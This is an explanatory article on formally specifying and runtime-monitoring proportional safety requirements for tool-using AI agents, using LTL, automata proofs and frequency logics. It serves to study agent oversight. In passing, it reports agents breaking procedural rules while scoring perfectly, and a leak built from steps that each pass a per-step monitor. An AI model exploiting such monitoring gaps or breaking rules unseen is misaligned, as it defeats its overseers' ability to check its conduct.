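# Specifying and monitoring safety requirements of the form "in most steps" or "in most episodes" for AI agents

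## What can "safe most of the time" mean?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through software tools, for example to search files, run code, send email or move money. The people who build and buy agents often state safety requirements as proportions, such as that at least 95% of an agent's actions be safe, or that it complete 99% of its tasks without a violation. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that writes requirements in a mathematical language and checks systems against them. Most of its tools are designed for requirements that something always or never happen. A proportion is looser and more ambiguous. It may apply to a whole run or to every stretch of a run, to single actions or to whole tasks, and to what an agent did or to what it would probably do, so the same run can meet the requirement in one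 sense and break it in another.

### Traces and monitors

All of these senses start from a *trace*, the recorded sequence of an agent's observable events. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a specification language for tool-using agents in which each trace entry holds a tool's name, the arguments the agent passed to it, the result and the entry's position in the sequence. Each position is a *step*. An *episode* is one complete run of the agent on one task, and it yields one finite trace. Episodes can be short. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) reports 357 traces from an agent built on Claude Sonnet, with lengths from 2 to 25 steps and a mean of 8.3.

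An *atomic proposition* is a basic statement that is true or false at each step, such as "this action is safe" or "this step calls the delete tool". It can refer only to what the trace records. For example, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that an agent must not destroy anything without prior approval. The paper applies this rule to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Those runs contain no approval events, so the rule could only flag risky actions by their type.

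A *runtime monitor* is a program that reads a trace while the agent produces it and reports a verdict on a specification. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, contrasts this with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system and so needs a complete description of it. A monitor examines one execution and doesn't need to know how the system works inside. This suits agents well, since according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, it is currently impractical to verify a whole system that contains a language model.

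### The language of "always" and "eventually"

The standard language for properties of traces is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. Its formulas join atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "implies" (→), and add operators that look forward along the trace from the current step:

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at the following step. The formula G(delete → X log) requires a log entry immediately after every deletion.
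- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before that one. With ¬delete U approve, the agent deletes nothing before an approval, and an approval does come.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step. F report requires the agent to file a report at some point.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step. G safe requires every step to be safe.

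Only X and U are basic operators. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, which means that there is no later step at which φ fails. The operators can be nested. For example, Elkoussy and Perez use G(search → F cite) to require that a citation eventually follow every search. Pnueli defines the operators for infinite traces. For a finite episode, "always" means up to the last step, and X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step.

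The LTL formula G safe requires every step to be safe, while F safe requires at least one safe step. LTL has no operator for requiring a share in between, such as most steps, and formulas built from X, U, F and G cannot in general express such a requirement.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties of programs into two types that call for different proofs. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formalized this distinction by treating a property P as the set of traces that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix with no continuation in P, so a violation occurs at an identifiable point and nothing later can undo it. P is a liveness property if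 every finite prefix has at least one continuation in P, so it is always still possible to satisfy P after finitely many steps.

G safe is a safety property, so the first unsafe step violates it permanently. F report is a liveness property, and a monitor cannot refute it while the agent is still running. Elkoussy and Perez therefore leave "eventually" constraints out of their step-by-step checks and evaluate them when the run has ended. The until operator combines the two types. In ¬delete U approve, "no deletion before approval" is the safety part and "an approval comes" is the liveness part. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

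A requirement that something happen becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) proposes service contracts under which an agent must bring about a stated condition by a fixed time, and a program outside the agent's session checks whether it did. If the agent finishes late, the record shows the recovery, but the verdict remains "violated".

The technical term "safety property" has little to do with harm. "The agent eventually reports a data leak" is a liveness property even though it protects people, while "the agent never writes in French" is a safety property. Usage also varies. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "safety property" for any temporal formula that an agent's plan should satisfy.

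### Six readings of one percentage

A trace has steps numbered 1 to n, and S(i, j) is the number of safe steps from step i to step j. *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (2020) sets out a frequency logic that is also based on counts of this kind, divided by the length of the stretch. The required proportion of safe steps is p. For requirements on whole episodes, ψ is the condition that an episode should satisfy, q is the required proportion of episodes that satisfy it, and M is the number of episodes.

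Take a trace of 20 steps in which steps 4, 12 and 13 are unsafe, and a required proportion of 80%.

| Reading | Requirement | The 20-step trace |
|---|---|---|
| Finished trace | S(1, n) / n ≥ p | Passes: 17/20 = 85% |
| Every prefix | S(1, m) / m ≥ p for every m from 1 to n | Fails, first at step 4: 3/4 = 75% |
| Every window of K steps | S(i, i + K − 1) / K ≥ p for every i from 1 to n − K + 1 | Fails for K = 5: 3/5 = 60% |
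| Long run | lim inf of S(1, n) / n ≥ p as n → ∞ | Open: the trace is finite |
| Episodes | (episodes that satisfy ψ) / M ≥ q | Supplies one episode out of M |
| Probability | Pr(a trace satisfies ψ) ≥ q | Open: one trace is no probability |

Under the finished-trace reading, only the total number of safe steps matters. If at least 80% of steps must be safe, a 20-step trace can contain four unsafe steps, and all four can come in a row at the end.

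The prefix reading applies the same test at every moment. After step 4 the share is 3/4, which is too low. Step 5 brings it back to exactly 80%, but the trace has already violated the requirement. The share drops below 80% again at step 13 (10/13, about 77%), stays below it at step 14 (11/14) and returns to 80% at step 15. Because later steps can't undo a violation, the prefix reading is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. It is also very strict about early mistakes. If the first unsafe step is step m, the share at that moment is (m − 1)/m, which is less than p whenever m is smaller than 1/(1 − p). At 80% that rules out any unsafe step among the first four. At 95% it rules out any among the first 19, so a 20-step episode allows only one unsafe step, the last. A milder version has to start the test after a grace period, and then needs a separate rule for the steps inside that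 period.

Windows treat early and late mistakes alike. With K = 5, one unsafe step in any five consecutive steps is acceptable, so step 4 does not violate the requirement. Steps 12 and 13 do, because both fall in each of the four windows that begin at steps 9 to 12, and only 60% of the steps in each of those windows are safe. The result also depends on K. With K = 20, the whole trace is a single window and passes. A trace shorter than K contains no window and passes by default, which is awkward for agents whose typical episode has eight steps. *SoK* points out that the usual true-or-false temporal formulas cannot express a rate over a rolling window unless the specifier writes it out as a finite list of cases or moves to a language with arithmetic.

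For an agent that runs without end, such as one that watches a mailbox, a requirement may concern the long-run share of safe steps. The running share can swing up and down for ever without settling on a value, so the formula uses the lim inf, the lowest level to which the share keeps returning. No finite stretch of steps affects the lim inf. The long-run reading is therefore a liveness property, since the agent could act unsafely for its first million steps and still meet the requirement if it behaved well enough afterwards. If our 20 steps repeated for ever, the long-run share would be 85%, but the 20 steps alone don't determine it.

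The episode reading counts runs, so it needs a condition ψ that defines a good run. The example trace is a bad episode if ψ is G safe, but a good one if ψ is "at least 80% of the steps are safe". A requirement can contain two proportions, as in "99% of episodes have at least 95% safe steps", and leaving out either one changes the requirement. A limit on the average over episodes is weaker still. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compares agents under a limit of one violation per episode. An agent trained with a penalty on the average number of violations met the limit on average but exceeded it in 1.3% of its episodes, with clean episodes offsetting the excess.

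A probability describes the traces that the agent would produce under stated conditions, including those nobody has seen. One can estimate it from episode counts, with sampling error, or from a model. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded traces. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, with fixed probabilities. *ProbGuard* uses the chain to estimate the probability that the agent will remain safe and raises an alert when the estimate drops below a threshold.

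*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) attaches a probability to a strict temporal condition. Its contracts separate hard rules from soft ones. With probability at least p, every step of a session must obey all the hard rules, and with probability at least p, every shortfall on the soft rules beyond a tolerance δ must end within k steps. In this framework, "95% compliant" means that at least 95% of sessions, in expectation, contain no step that breaks a hard rule, not that one step in twenty may break one.

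### From safe steps to safe episodes

The difference between those two meanings of "95%" is large. Suppose that each step is safe with probability 95%, independently of the others. The agent then meets a 95% requirement on steps, but a 20-step episode has only about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing no unsafe step. For 95% of such episodes to contain no unsafe step, each step must be safe with probability 0.95^(1/20), about 99.74%.

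In general, if a fraction r of steps are safe, a fraction r^n of n-step episodes have no unsafe steps, so the conversion from step rate to episode rate depends on episode length. When r is 95%, about 90% of two-step episodes have no unsafe steps, but only 28% of 25-step episodes do. Dhodapkar and Pishori's traces range from 2 to 25 steps.

The independence assumption is convenient but probably false. Without it, the step rate determines only a range for the share of clean episodes. If 5% of steps are unsafe, 20-step episodes contain one unsafe step each on average. No episode is clean if the unsafe steps are spread evenly, but 95% are clean if the unsafe steps completely fill the other 5%. A required episode rate can still be converted into a sufficient step rate without assuming independence. If 0.25% of steps are unsafe, there is on average one unsafe step per 20 episodes, so at most 5%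 of episodes can contain any. A safe-step rate of 99.75% therefore guarantees that at least 95% of 20-step episodes are clean, and it is barely stricter than the 99.74% computed above.

Measurements suggest that failures cluster. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated safety test, ran an agent under attack through the same 180 scenarios twice, once with a limit of four conversation turns and once with a limit of ten. With the higher limit, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 62.9% to 80.0% in scenarios designed to provoke instability over long tasks, and from 30.9% to 35.5% across the other 14 risk categories. If every turn had carried the same independent risk, the 35.5% would have been about 60%. Some episodes may have ended before the tenth turn, which would explain part of the difference. The rest seems to arise because some scenarios are dangerous from the start and others are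 hardly dangerous at all.

Dhodapkar and Pishori found a similar mixture across kinds of work. All 100 of their research and communication traces ended in a violation, compared with 2 of 67 code debugging traces, so a single step rate for that agent would not describe either kind of work. Failures are not independent between agents either. When Bhardwaj and colleagues had one instance of a model hand its work to another instance of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed.

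The arithmetic also assumes that an episode is safe whenever all its steps are. Dhodapkar and Pishori give a counterexample in which an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails the summary outside the company. A judge who sees the steps one at a time may approve each of them, so 100% of the steps count as safe even though the episode leaks confidential data. Ruling out this kind of harm requires a condition on the whole trace, such as G(read_confidential → G ¬send_external), because no threshold on step labels can do it.

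Good outcomes cannot replace step counts either, because an agent can break rules and still reach a good outcome. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 traces with a perfect score on a benchmark that grades only the final database state and the agent's final message. In 48 of them, the agent had broken at least one procedural rule. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting counts per step for finding faults and for rules that must hold at every step, and counts per episode for decisions about release. That seems right, though the episode length should be reported with both counts.

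### A share of what?

"The proportion of safe actions" can correctly describe different figures, depending on the denominator. So far the denominator has been all steps. Suppose that 14 of the 20 steps in the example only read public web pages, and that the three unsafe steps are among the other six, which are risky. Then 3/6, or 50%, of the risky steps were safe. Suppose instead that a guard blocked the three unsafe actions before they took effect. Then 17/20, or 85%, of the attempted actions were safe, but 17/17, or 100%, of the completed actions were safe.

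Counting completed actions measures what reached the world, while counting attempts measures how much the guard had to stop. A share over all steps is also easy to inflate. If the agent reads 40 more public pages, the safe share in the example trace rises to 57/60, or 95%, with the same three unsafe actions, while the share over risky steps stays at 50%. Risky steps are usually the better denominator for a requirement meant to limit harm, but someone must then define "risky", and an agent's score will depend on that definition.

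Attempts also need a counting rule. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's set-ups, the guard blocks a forbidden call with a warning but allows the identical call if the agent repeats it. An agent that repeats the call has made two unsafe attempts and completed one unsafe action. Retry counts can also mislead. In the unguarded variants in *MetaAct* (2026), a study of action rules for agents in simulated environments, the retries came from commands that the environment could not parse, so the retry rates (88.6% in one case) are not comparable with rates of retries after a rule violation.

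The same study prefers episodes to actions as the denominator in the SciWorld environment, because survivorship distorts the rate per action. Episodes that end early add few actions to the total, so long episodes dominate it. In WebShop, where episodes are capped at 15 steps and the variants took similar total numbers of actions, both denominators led to the same conclusion. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must keep some users' information from others, computes one rate over the pieces of information at risk and another over runs. The first rate pools leaks from repeated runs of a scenario, so a leak that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred in every run.

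The same monitor verdicts can give different percentages, depending on which runs are counted. The rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and on 2,292 of all 6,680 runs under attack (34.3%). Dantas and colleagues divide by all tasks and count only those that the agent completed both correctly and safely, so an agent cannot score well by refusing to act. They report a study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This is a single study, and they grade the certainty of such evidence as very low.

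A requirement such as "95% safe" is ambiguous unless it specifies what the percentage is measured over. It must also state whether a run with no steps to count passes, fails or is excluded, because the share is then 0/0. Kekatos and colleagues excluded 96 of 6,899 runs because the agent had made no tool calls in them.

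## Why can ordinary temporal logic not say "in most steps"?

Every LTL formula compiles into a machine with a fixed number of states. To check that at least half of the steps are safe, the machine would have to track how many more safe steps the agent needs, and that number can grow without limit. LTL therefore has no formula for this requirement that works on traces of every length. If the trace or window has a maximum length, the number has a maximum too, and a formula exists, though it may be far too long to write down.

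### LTL, first-order logic and star-free expressions

Logicians call a set of traces a *language*, so each requirement defines the language of traces that satisfy it. Over finite traces, LTL defines exactly the same languages as two other notations that look quite different.

In first-order logic with order, variables stand for steps. Its formulas contain propositions about a step, such as search(x), comparisons between steps, such as x < y, and the quantifiers "for every step" (∀) and "for some step" (∃). The LTL formula G(search → F cite) becomes ∀x (search(x) → ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ cite(y))).

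Star-free expressions are a variant of regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. A regular expression builds a set of traces from single steps using union (this or that), concatenation (this, then that) and the star, which repeats a pattern any number of times. A star-free expression cannot use the star but can use complement (every trace except these), which can sometimes replace it. For example, the set A* of all traces is star-free, even though it is written with a star, because it is the complement of the empty set, as *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) notes. G safe is also star-free, because it is the complement of A* unsafe A*, the set of traces with an unsafe step somewhere.

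McNaughton and Papert proved that first-order logic and star-free expressions define the same languages of finite traces, according to the history in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022). The link to temporal logic comes from Hans Kamp's 1968 doctoral thesis. Kamp's logic had both "until" and "since", its counterpart for the past. *Specifying Robustness* (2013) credits Gabbay and colleagues with translating such formulas into LTL, so past operators are convenient but don't let LTL express any new properties.

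All of these languages are *regular*, which means that a finite automaton can recognise them. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It reads a trace one step at a time, and its current state and the step it reads determine its next state. When the trace ends, it accepts or rejects according to the state it is in. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which presents the agent supervisor ContrAgent, calls compiling a finite-trace formula into such an automaton the canonical way to build a monitor.

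### No finite automaton can check for half

Suppose an automaton with k states accepts exactly the traces in which at least half of the steps are safe. Consider the k + 1 traces that contain only unsafe steps and have lengths 1 to k + 1. There are more of these traces than states, so two of them, with lengths i < j, leave the automaton in the same state.

Suppose i safe steps are now added to both traces. The trace that began with i unsafe steps has a safe share of exactly one half, so the automaton must accept it. The one that began with j unsafe steps has a safe share of i/(i + j), which is less than half, so the automaton must reject it. But the automaton was in the same state after the unsafe steps of each trace and then read the same i safe steps, so it ends in the same state and must accept both or reject both. This contradiction arises for every k, so no finite automaton recognises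 this language, and no LTL formula defines it.

The same argument works for any required share p strictly between 0 and 1. After m unsafe steps, the agent needs at least m·p/(1 − p) safe ones to reach p, which is 19 safe steps for each unsafe step at 95%. The number of safe steps needed grows without limit as m grows, so we can choose k + 1 values of m that all require different numbers, and two of them must lead to the same state. The argument doesn't apply at p = 0, where every trace passes, or at p = 1, where the requirement is G safe.

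LTL still can't express the requirement if the share must hold at every moment, as in the prefix reading. An agent that starts with m safe steps may then take m unsafe ones before the share falls below half, so the automaton would need a different state for each m. This is the same as matching brackets, where each safe step opens a bracket, each unsafe step closes one, and no bracket may close before it opens. *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn, 2020) uses balanced brackets to show that adding an operator for "at least half of the past steps" takes LTL beyond the regular languages.

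It also follows that first-order logic with order cannot express "most". Logicians and linguists study words like "most" as *generalised quantifiers*. *Generalized Quantifiers and Natural Language* (Barwise and Cooper, 1981) proved that first-order logic cannot define "more than half". It can express "at least three", since ∃x ∃y ∃z can pick out three different steps. "Most" is harder because it compares the number of safe steps with the number of unsafe steps, and neither number has a limit. Logicians who want to express "most" have to add it to the logic. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn, for example, add a quantifier M, where Mx φ(x) means that at least half of the positions satisfy φ.

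### Long-run shares on infinite traces

A run on an infinite trace has no last state, so a *Büchi automaton* accepts the trace if some run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Every LTL formula on infinite traces has an equivalent Büchi automaton, and these automata cannot check a long-run share either.

Suppose a Büchi automaton with k states accepts exactly those traces whose long-run share of safe steps is at least p. It must then accept an infinite trace of identical blocks, each with k unsafe steps followed by enough safe steps to bring the share up to p. While reading the k unsafe steps in a block, an accepting run passes through k + 1 states, counting the one it starts in, so it visits some state twice and completes a loop. If the unsafe steps in that loop are repeated in every block, the run still passes through an accepting state infinitely often, so the automaton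 accepts the new trace too. But each repetition adds at least one unsafe step to the block, and enough repetitions push the long-run share below p, so the automaton accepts a trace it should reject.

### "Every second step" is a different gap

LTL has another, smaller gap that is easy to confuse with this one. *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983) considers a proposition that must hold at every second step and may or may not hold in between. For example, an agent might have to save a checkpoint at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. LTL cannot express this requirement, but a regular expression can, by repeating the pattern "checkpoint, then anything".

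The formula checkpoint ∧ G(checkpoint → X ¬checkpoint) ∧ G(¬checkpoint → X checkpoint) is too strict because it requires the agent to alternate between saving a checkpoint and not saving one. An agent that saves a checkpoint at every step meets the requirement but violates the formula.

Wolper's proof uses traces with i checkpoint steps, then one step without a checkpoint, then checkpoints forever. Such a trace meets the requirement when i is odd and breaks it when i is even. Wolper showed that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces with i > n, so its truth value on them cannot depend on whether i is odd. The proof is by induction on the parts of the formula. Each "next" moves the point of evaluation one step closer to the gap, and n of them cannot reach it. An "until" can cover any distance, but the parts of the formula it checks along the way have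 the same truth values at all the early steps, so the number of these steps makes no difference.

Cohen, Perrin and Pin (1993), in *On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic*, proved that LTL can express a language of finite traces exactly when the language's syntactic semigroup, an algebraic object built from it, is finite and aperiodic. The semigroup is finite exactly when some finite automaton recognises the language. It is *aperiodic* if, for any block of steps x and any large enough m, replacing m repetitions of x with m + 1 never changes whether a trace belongs to the language. *Varieties* (2015) writes this as x^m = x^(m+1). LTL therefore cannot express "every second step", which a finite automaton can recognise but which is not aperiodic, or "at least half", which no finite automaton can recognise.

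Fixing one gap therefore need not fix the other. Wolper added an operator for every regular pattern and found that satisfiability testing stayed in the same complexity class as for LTL. The industrial language PSL also adds regular expressions to LTL (Lodaya and Pandya, 2017, *Deterministic Temporal Logics and Interval Constraints*). *When Do You Start Counting?* (Ho and Madnani, 2024) lists work on *modulo counting*, which adds operators for conditions such as "the number of errors so far is a multiple of three". All of these extensions can state "every second step", but they define only regular properties, so frequency requirements such as "at least half" need a different kind of operator.

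Wolper also thought "expressively complete", the usual description of LTL, was a poor term for use in computer science. It means only that LTL has the same expressive power as first-order logic with order. He was right, at least for anyone who takes the term to mean that LTL can express whatever a specifier might need.

### Fixed counts and short episodes

LTL can count up to a fixed number. The formula ¬F(unsafe ∧ X F unsafe) allows at most one unsafe step in the whole trace, because it rules out an unsafe step followed by another. Extending the pattern to six nested occurrences of "unsafe" allows at most five unsafe steps.

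This is enough to express a proportion when episodes have a maximum length. On a finished trace, "at least 95% of steps are safe" means that the trace has at least 20 times as many steps as unsafe steps. That is equivalent to an endless list of conditions:

- if there is at least one unsafe step, the trace has at least 20 steps;
- if there are at least two, it has at least 40;
- if there are at least three, it has at least 60, and so on.

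LTL can express each condition. Nested F operators count the unsafe steps, and 19 nested X operators in front of "true" require the episode to have at least 20 steps. A formula must be finite, but if the software stops every episode at 25 steps, two conditions are enough, and the second amounts to "at most one unsafe step". That would cover all the traces that Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded. A limit of 1,000 steps requires 51 conditions, which a short script can generate. So for many of today's agents, the impossibility proof is less of an obstacle than it seems.

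*A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) introduces a logic for series whose length is known in advance. The paper says that ordinary finite-trace LTL does not "directly" compare a frequency with a target. One of its examples is a set of six generated pictures of engineers, which should show three men and three women. Only 20 of the 64 possible sequences are balanced, so an LTL formula could express the target indirectly by listing them. The frequency logic can express the target frequency itself, as well as whether the remaining pictures can still restore the balance.

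### The cost of a window

A window with a fixed number of steps has a bounded count too, so LTL can express a proportion over it. The difficulty is size. Suppose that an agent may take at most 5 unsafe steps in any 100 consecutive steps, and consider traces of at least 100 steps. The obvious encoding lists every way to place six unsafe steps in a window and forbids each one with a formula such as

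G ¬(unsafe ∧ X^3 unsafe ∧ X^17 unsafe ∧ X^40 unsafe ∧ X^41 unsafe ∧ X^88 unsafe),

where X^3 stands for three nested X operators. The number of placements is C(100, 6) = 1,192,052,400. A program that checks the same requirement needs a buffer of 100 bits, one for each recent step, and a counter. At each new step it drops the oldest bit, stores the newest, adjusts the counter and compares it with 5.

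The list needs only the placements that begin with an unsafe step, because G applies the rule from every step onwards. This leaves C(99, 5) = 71,523,144 placements. A recursive definition is much shorter. "At least k unsafe steps among the next m" holds if this step is unsafe and at least k − 1 of the following m − 1 are, or if at least k of the following m − 1 are. Starting from k = 6 and m = 100, this takes fewer than 600 definitions, provided that the specification language lets users name and reuse subformulas. The figure of 1.2 billion therefore comes from listing every combination, which LTL itself does not require.

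However, compiling the formula into a deterministic automaton still produces a large number of states. Any two placements of five unsafe steps among the last 99 permit different continuations, so the automaton needs a separate state for each placement. The 100-bit buffer holds the same information without a table of states.

| Requirement | States in the smallest deterministic automaton | LTL formula? |
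|---|---|---|
| Every step is safe | 2 | Yes |
| At most 5 unsafe steps in the whole trace | 7 | Yes |
| At most 5 unsafe steps in any 100 | At least 71,523,144 | Yes |
| A checkpoint at every second step | 3 | No |
| At least half of the steps are safe | No finite number is enough | No |

LTL can express a requirement that needs 71 million states but not one that needs three, so the number of states evidently does not determine whether LTL can express a requirement. Even when an LTL formula exists, the equivalence theorems do not guarantee a short one. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* describes one known translation from suitable automata to LTL as double-exponential.

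### Two statements about rolling rates

*SoK*, the fact-checking survey, makes two statements about rolling windows that seem to conflict. It says that a rate over such a window is not a property of Boolean past-time LTL (LTL with operators that look backwards), but also that a finite encoding can express the rate.

The statements are compatible if the window has a fixed number of steps. Past-time LTL has no operator that takes a percentage and a window length as parameters, but one can write a formula for any particular percentage and length. For such windows, "not a property of past-time LTL" is therefore too strong as a claim about expressive power, though it is sound as advice about which language to use.

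No finite temporal logic formula can encode a share counted from the start of an unbounded trace. According to *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model*, a 2026 survey of intrusion detection, a monitor can check propositional past-time formulas with a fixed amount of memory, however long the trace. A running share needs a counter, which takes more bits as the trace grows. This growth hardly matters in engineering practice, since 20 bits are enough to count a million steps, but it still puts the property outside the logic.

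Windows measured in hours are different because an hour may contain any number of steps. Ho and Madnani note that Metric Interval Temporal Logic, a widely used timed logic, cannot express even a fixed count such as "at most k context switches in every M time units". Kekatos and colleagues use a richer language, metric first-order temporal logic, which combines time limits with quantifiers over data, to express a policy on three actuations (commands to a physical device) within six hours. A percentage per hour is harder to express than a count per hour. If nothing limits the number of steps in an hour, the proof about half applies within a single hour.

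All of these limits concern formulas whose atomic propositions describe single steps. ContrAgent computes each atomic proposition from the current event and the stored state of the session. If that state included a count of all steps and a count of safe ones, an atomic proposition could be "the safe share so far is at least 95%", and G of that proposition would express the prefix reading in ordinary LTL. The program that computes the proposition would then do the counting, so a satisfiability checker or model checker given only the formula would treat the proposition as an arbitrary true-or-false label. It could not deduce, for example, that a trace that begins with an unsafe step has already failed.

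## Which operators express frequencies?

Logicians have added frequencies to temporal logic in several ways. Some relax "until" or "always", so that a formula must hold at only a share of the steps. Others let formulas compare counts, or replace true and false with a number between 0 and 1. The operators differ in where the count starts and stops and in what the count is divided by, so each can express only some of the six readings of a percentage.

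In the definitions below, #φ(j) is the number of steps, among the first j, at which φ holds. If φ is a temporal formula, it holds at a step when the trace from that step onward satisfies it.

### Frequency until

Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2012), in *Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic*, wanted to state requirements such as that a real-time system meet its deadlines in at least 95% of cases. Their logic, fLTL, has the syntax of LTL except that every "until" carries a rational number r between 0 and 1. The formula φ U^r ψ holds on an infinite trace if there is some j ≥ 0 for which

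ψ holds at step j + 1, and #φ(j) ≥ r · j.

ψ must hold at some step, and φ must hold in at least a fraction r of the steps before that step. With r = 1, this is the ordinary "until".

Their example is the formula a U^1/2 b on the trace c b a a b b c c c …, which continues with c forever. The letter b occurs at steps 2, 5 and 6. The only step before step 2 is not an a. Two of the four steps before step 5 are a's, as are two of the five before step 6. Only step 5 meets the required ratio of 1/2, but one such step is enough, so the trace satisfies the formula.

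For an agent, safe U^0.95 report requires the agent to report at some point, and at least 95% of the steps before that report to be safe. A weakness is that this need not be the first report. An agent that first reports after too many unsafe steps can still satisfy the formula by taking enough safe steps to reach 95% and then reporting again. Bollig and colleagues mention a variant that considers only the first step at which ψ (here, report) holds, which would prevent this.

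Negating the operator gives a condition on every step. If the label start marks only the first step, then ¬(unsafe U^0.2 ¬start) holds when the unsafe share of the steps so far never reaches 20%. This is nearly the prefix reading at 80%, but it rejects a trace whose safe share is exactly 80% at any point, because the negation of "at least" is "less than". Without the label, the formula inside the negation would be unsafe U^0.2 true, which every trace satisfies before the agent has done anything, because zero out of zero steps meets every ratio.

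Frequency until can also force counts to be equal. Suppose that each step before "done" is a search, a check or a write, and that "done" then holds for ever. The formula

(search U^1/3 G done) ∧ (check U^1/3 G done) ∧ (write U^1/3 G done)

requires each kind of step to make up at least a third of the steps before "done". Three shares of at least a third can only add up to one if each is exactly a third. Bollig and colleagues use this trick, together with a fixed order of the letters, to define languages that are not even context-free, meaning that an automaton with a single stack cannot recognise them. Balanced brackets need only one stack, so this logic goes well beyond them.

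### Past majority and the most frequent letter

The operators of Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn look back along a finite trace. Past majority, PM φ, holds at step i if

#φ(i − 1) ≥ (i − 1)/2,

so φ must have held at no fewer than half of the earlier steps. The current step does not count. The formula G(deploy → PM test) requires that whenever a coding agent deploys something, at least half of its earlier steps were tests. The ratio is fixed at one half. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn note that one could define the operator for any fraction p, which can be written PM^p.

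To show what the operator can do, they give a formula about requests (r) and grants (g):

G(r ↔ ¬g) ∧ G PM r ∧ G F(g ∧ PM g).

The first part makes every step either a request or a grant. The second ensures that earlier grants never outnumber earlier requests. On a finite trace, G F φ requires φ to hold at the last step, so the third part requires the trace to end with a grant and at least half of the steps before it to be grants. The second part allows at most half, so exactly half of those steps are grants. If each request opens a bracket and each grant closes one, the steps before the last form a balanced sequence.

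Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn describe the formula as the language of balanced parentheses, but it requires an extra grant at the end, so the shortest trace that satisfies it is a single grant with no request. This is harmless if we treat the last grant as an end marker. But the safety requirement G PM safe never counts the last step of a trace, so an unsafe final action by an agent would go undetected. Appending an end marker to the trace solves the problem.

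The second operator, MFL σ, holds at a step if no other letter (atomic proposition) has occurred more often than σ at the earlier steps. If the request formula uses MFL instead of PM, and ¬(r ∧ g) instead of r ↔ ¬g, it allows idle steps, with neither a request nor a grant. For example, under the requirement G(publish → MFL check), an agent may publish only when it has used no other tool more often than its fact-checker. This condition is weak if there are many tools. An agent that calls ten tools equally often satisfies it, although only 10% of its calls are checks. MFL also accepts only single letters, whereas PM accepts any formula.

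### Frequency globally

Relaxing "always" leads to the long-run reading. Forejt and Krčál (2015), in *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, keep the ordinary "until" and add an operator G^p. On an infinite trace, G^p φ holds if

lim inf of #φ(n)/n ≥ p as n → ∞.

One example is a network service that must sometimes shut down for maintenance and cannot answer queries while it is down. The formula G F maintenance ∧ G^0.95(query → X reply) requires that maintenance happen infinitely often and that "if a query arrives, a reply follows at the next step" be true in at least 95% of steps in the long run.

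The denominator here is all steps, including those without a query, where the implication is automatically true. If queries arrive at half of the steps, roughly the rate in the example, up to 10% of them can go unanswered, because those make up only 5% of all steps. For an agent that watches a mailbox and receives an email at one step in a hundred, G^0.95(email → X reply) holds even if the agent never replies.

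G^1 is also weaker than G. An agent that acts unsafely at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies G^1 safe because the share of unsafe steps tends to zero, even though the unsafe actions never stop. In the service example, G^1 allows the controller to perform maintenance infinitely often, as long as the maintenance becomes rarer over time.

The operators can be nested, but Forejt and Krčál point out that nested frequency operators can always be eliminated, at the price of an exponentially longer formula. Since no finite stretch of steps affects a long-run share, G^q ψ has the same truth value at every step of a trace, and one can replace an inner G^q ψ by "true" in one case and "false" in the other:

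(G^q ψ and the outer formula with "true") or (¬G^q ψ and the outer formula with "false").

Each elimination roughly doubles the formula.

The 2012 logic and the 2015 logic are both called fLTL, so a result about one may not apply to the other. The 2012 logic relaxes U and counts over finite stretches, while the 2015 logic relaxes only G and takes a limit. Satisfiability is undecidable for the 2012 logic. For the 2015 logic, one can compute the probability that a Markov chain satisfies a formula about as easily as for LTL.

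### Conditional frequency

A requirement such as "of the risky steps, 95% were approved" needs its own denominator. Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki (2011), in *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking*, provide one with the operator Q^I(φ ∣ ψ) ≥ q, where I is an interval of steps counted from the current one. (They write the bound as a subscript.) For a bounded interval, it holds if

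(number of steps in I with both φ and ψ) / (number of steps in I with ψ) ≥ q,

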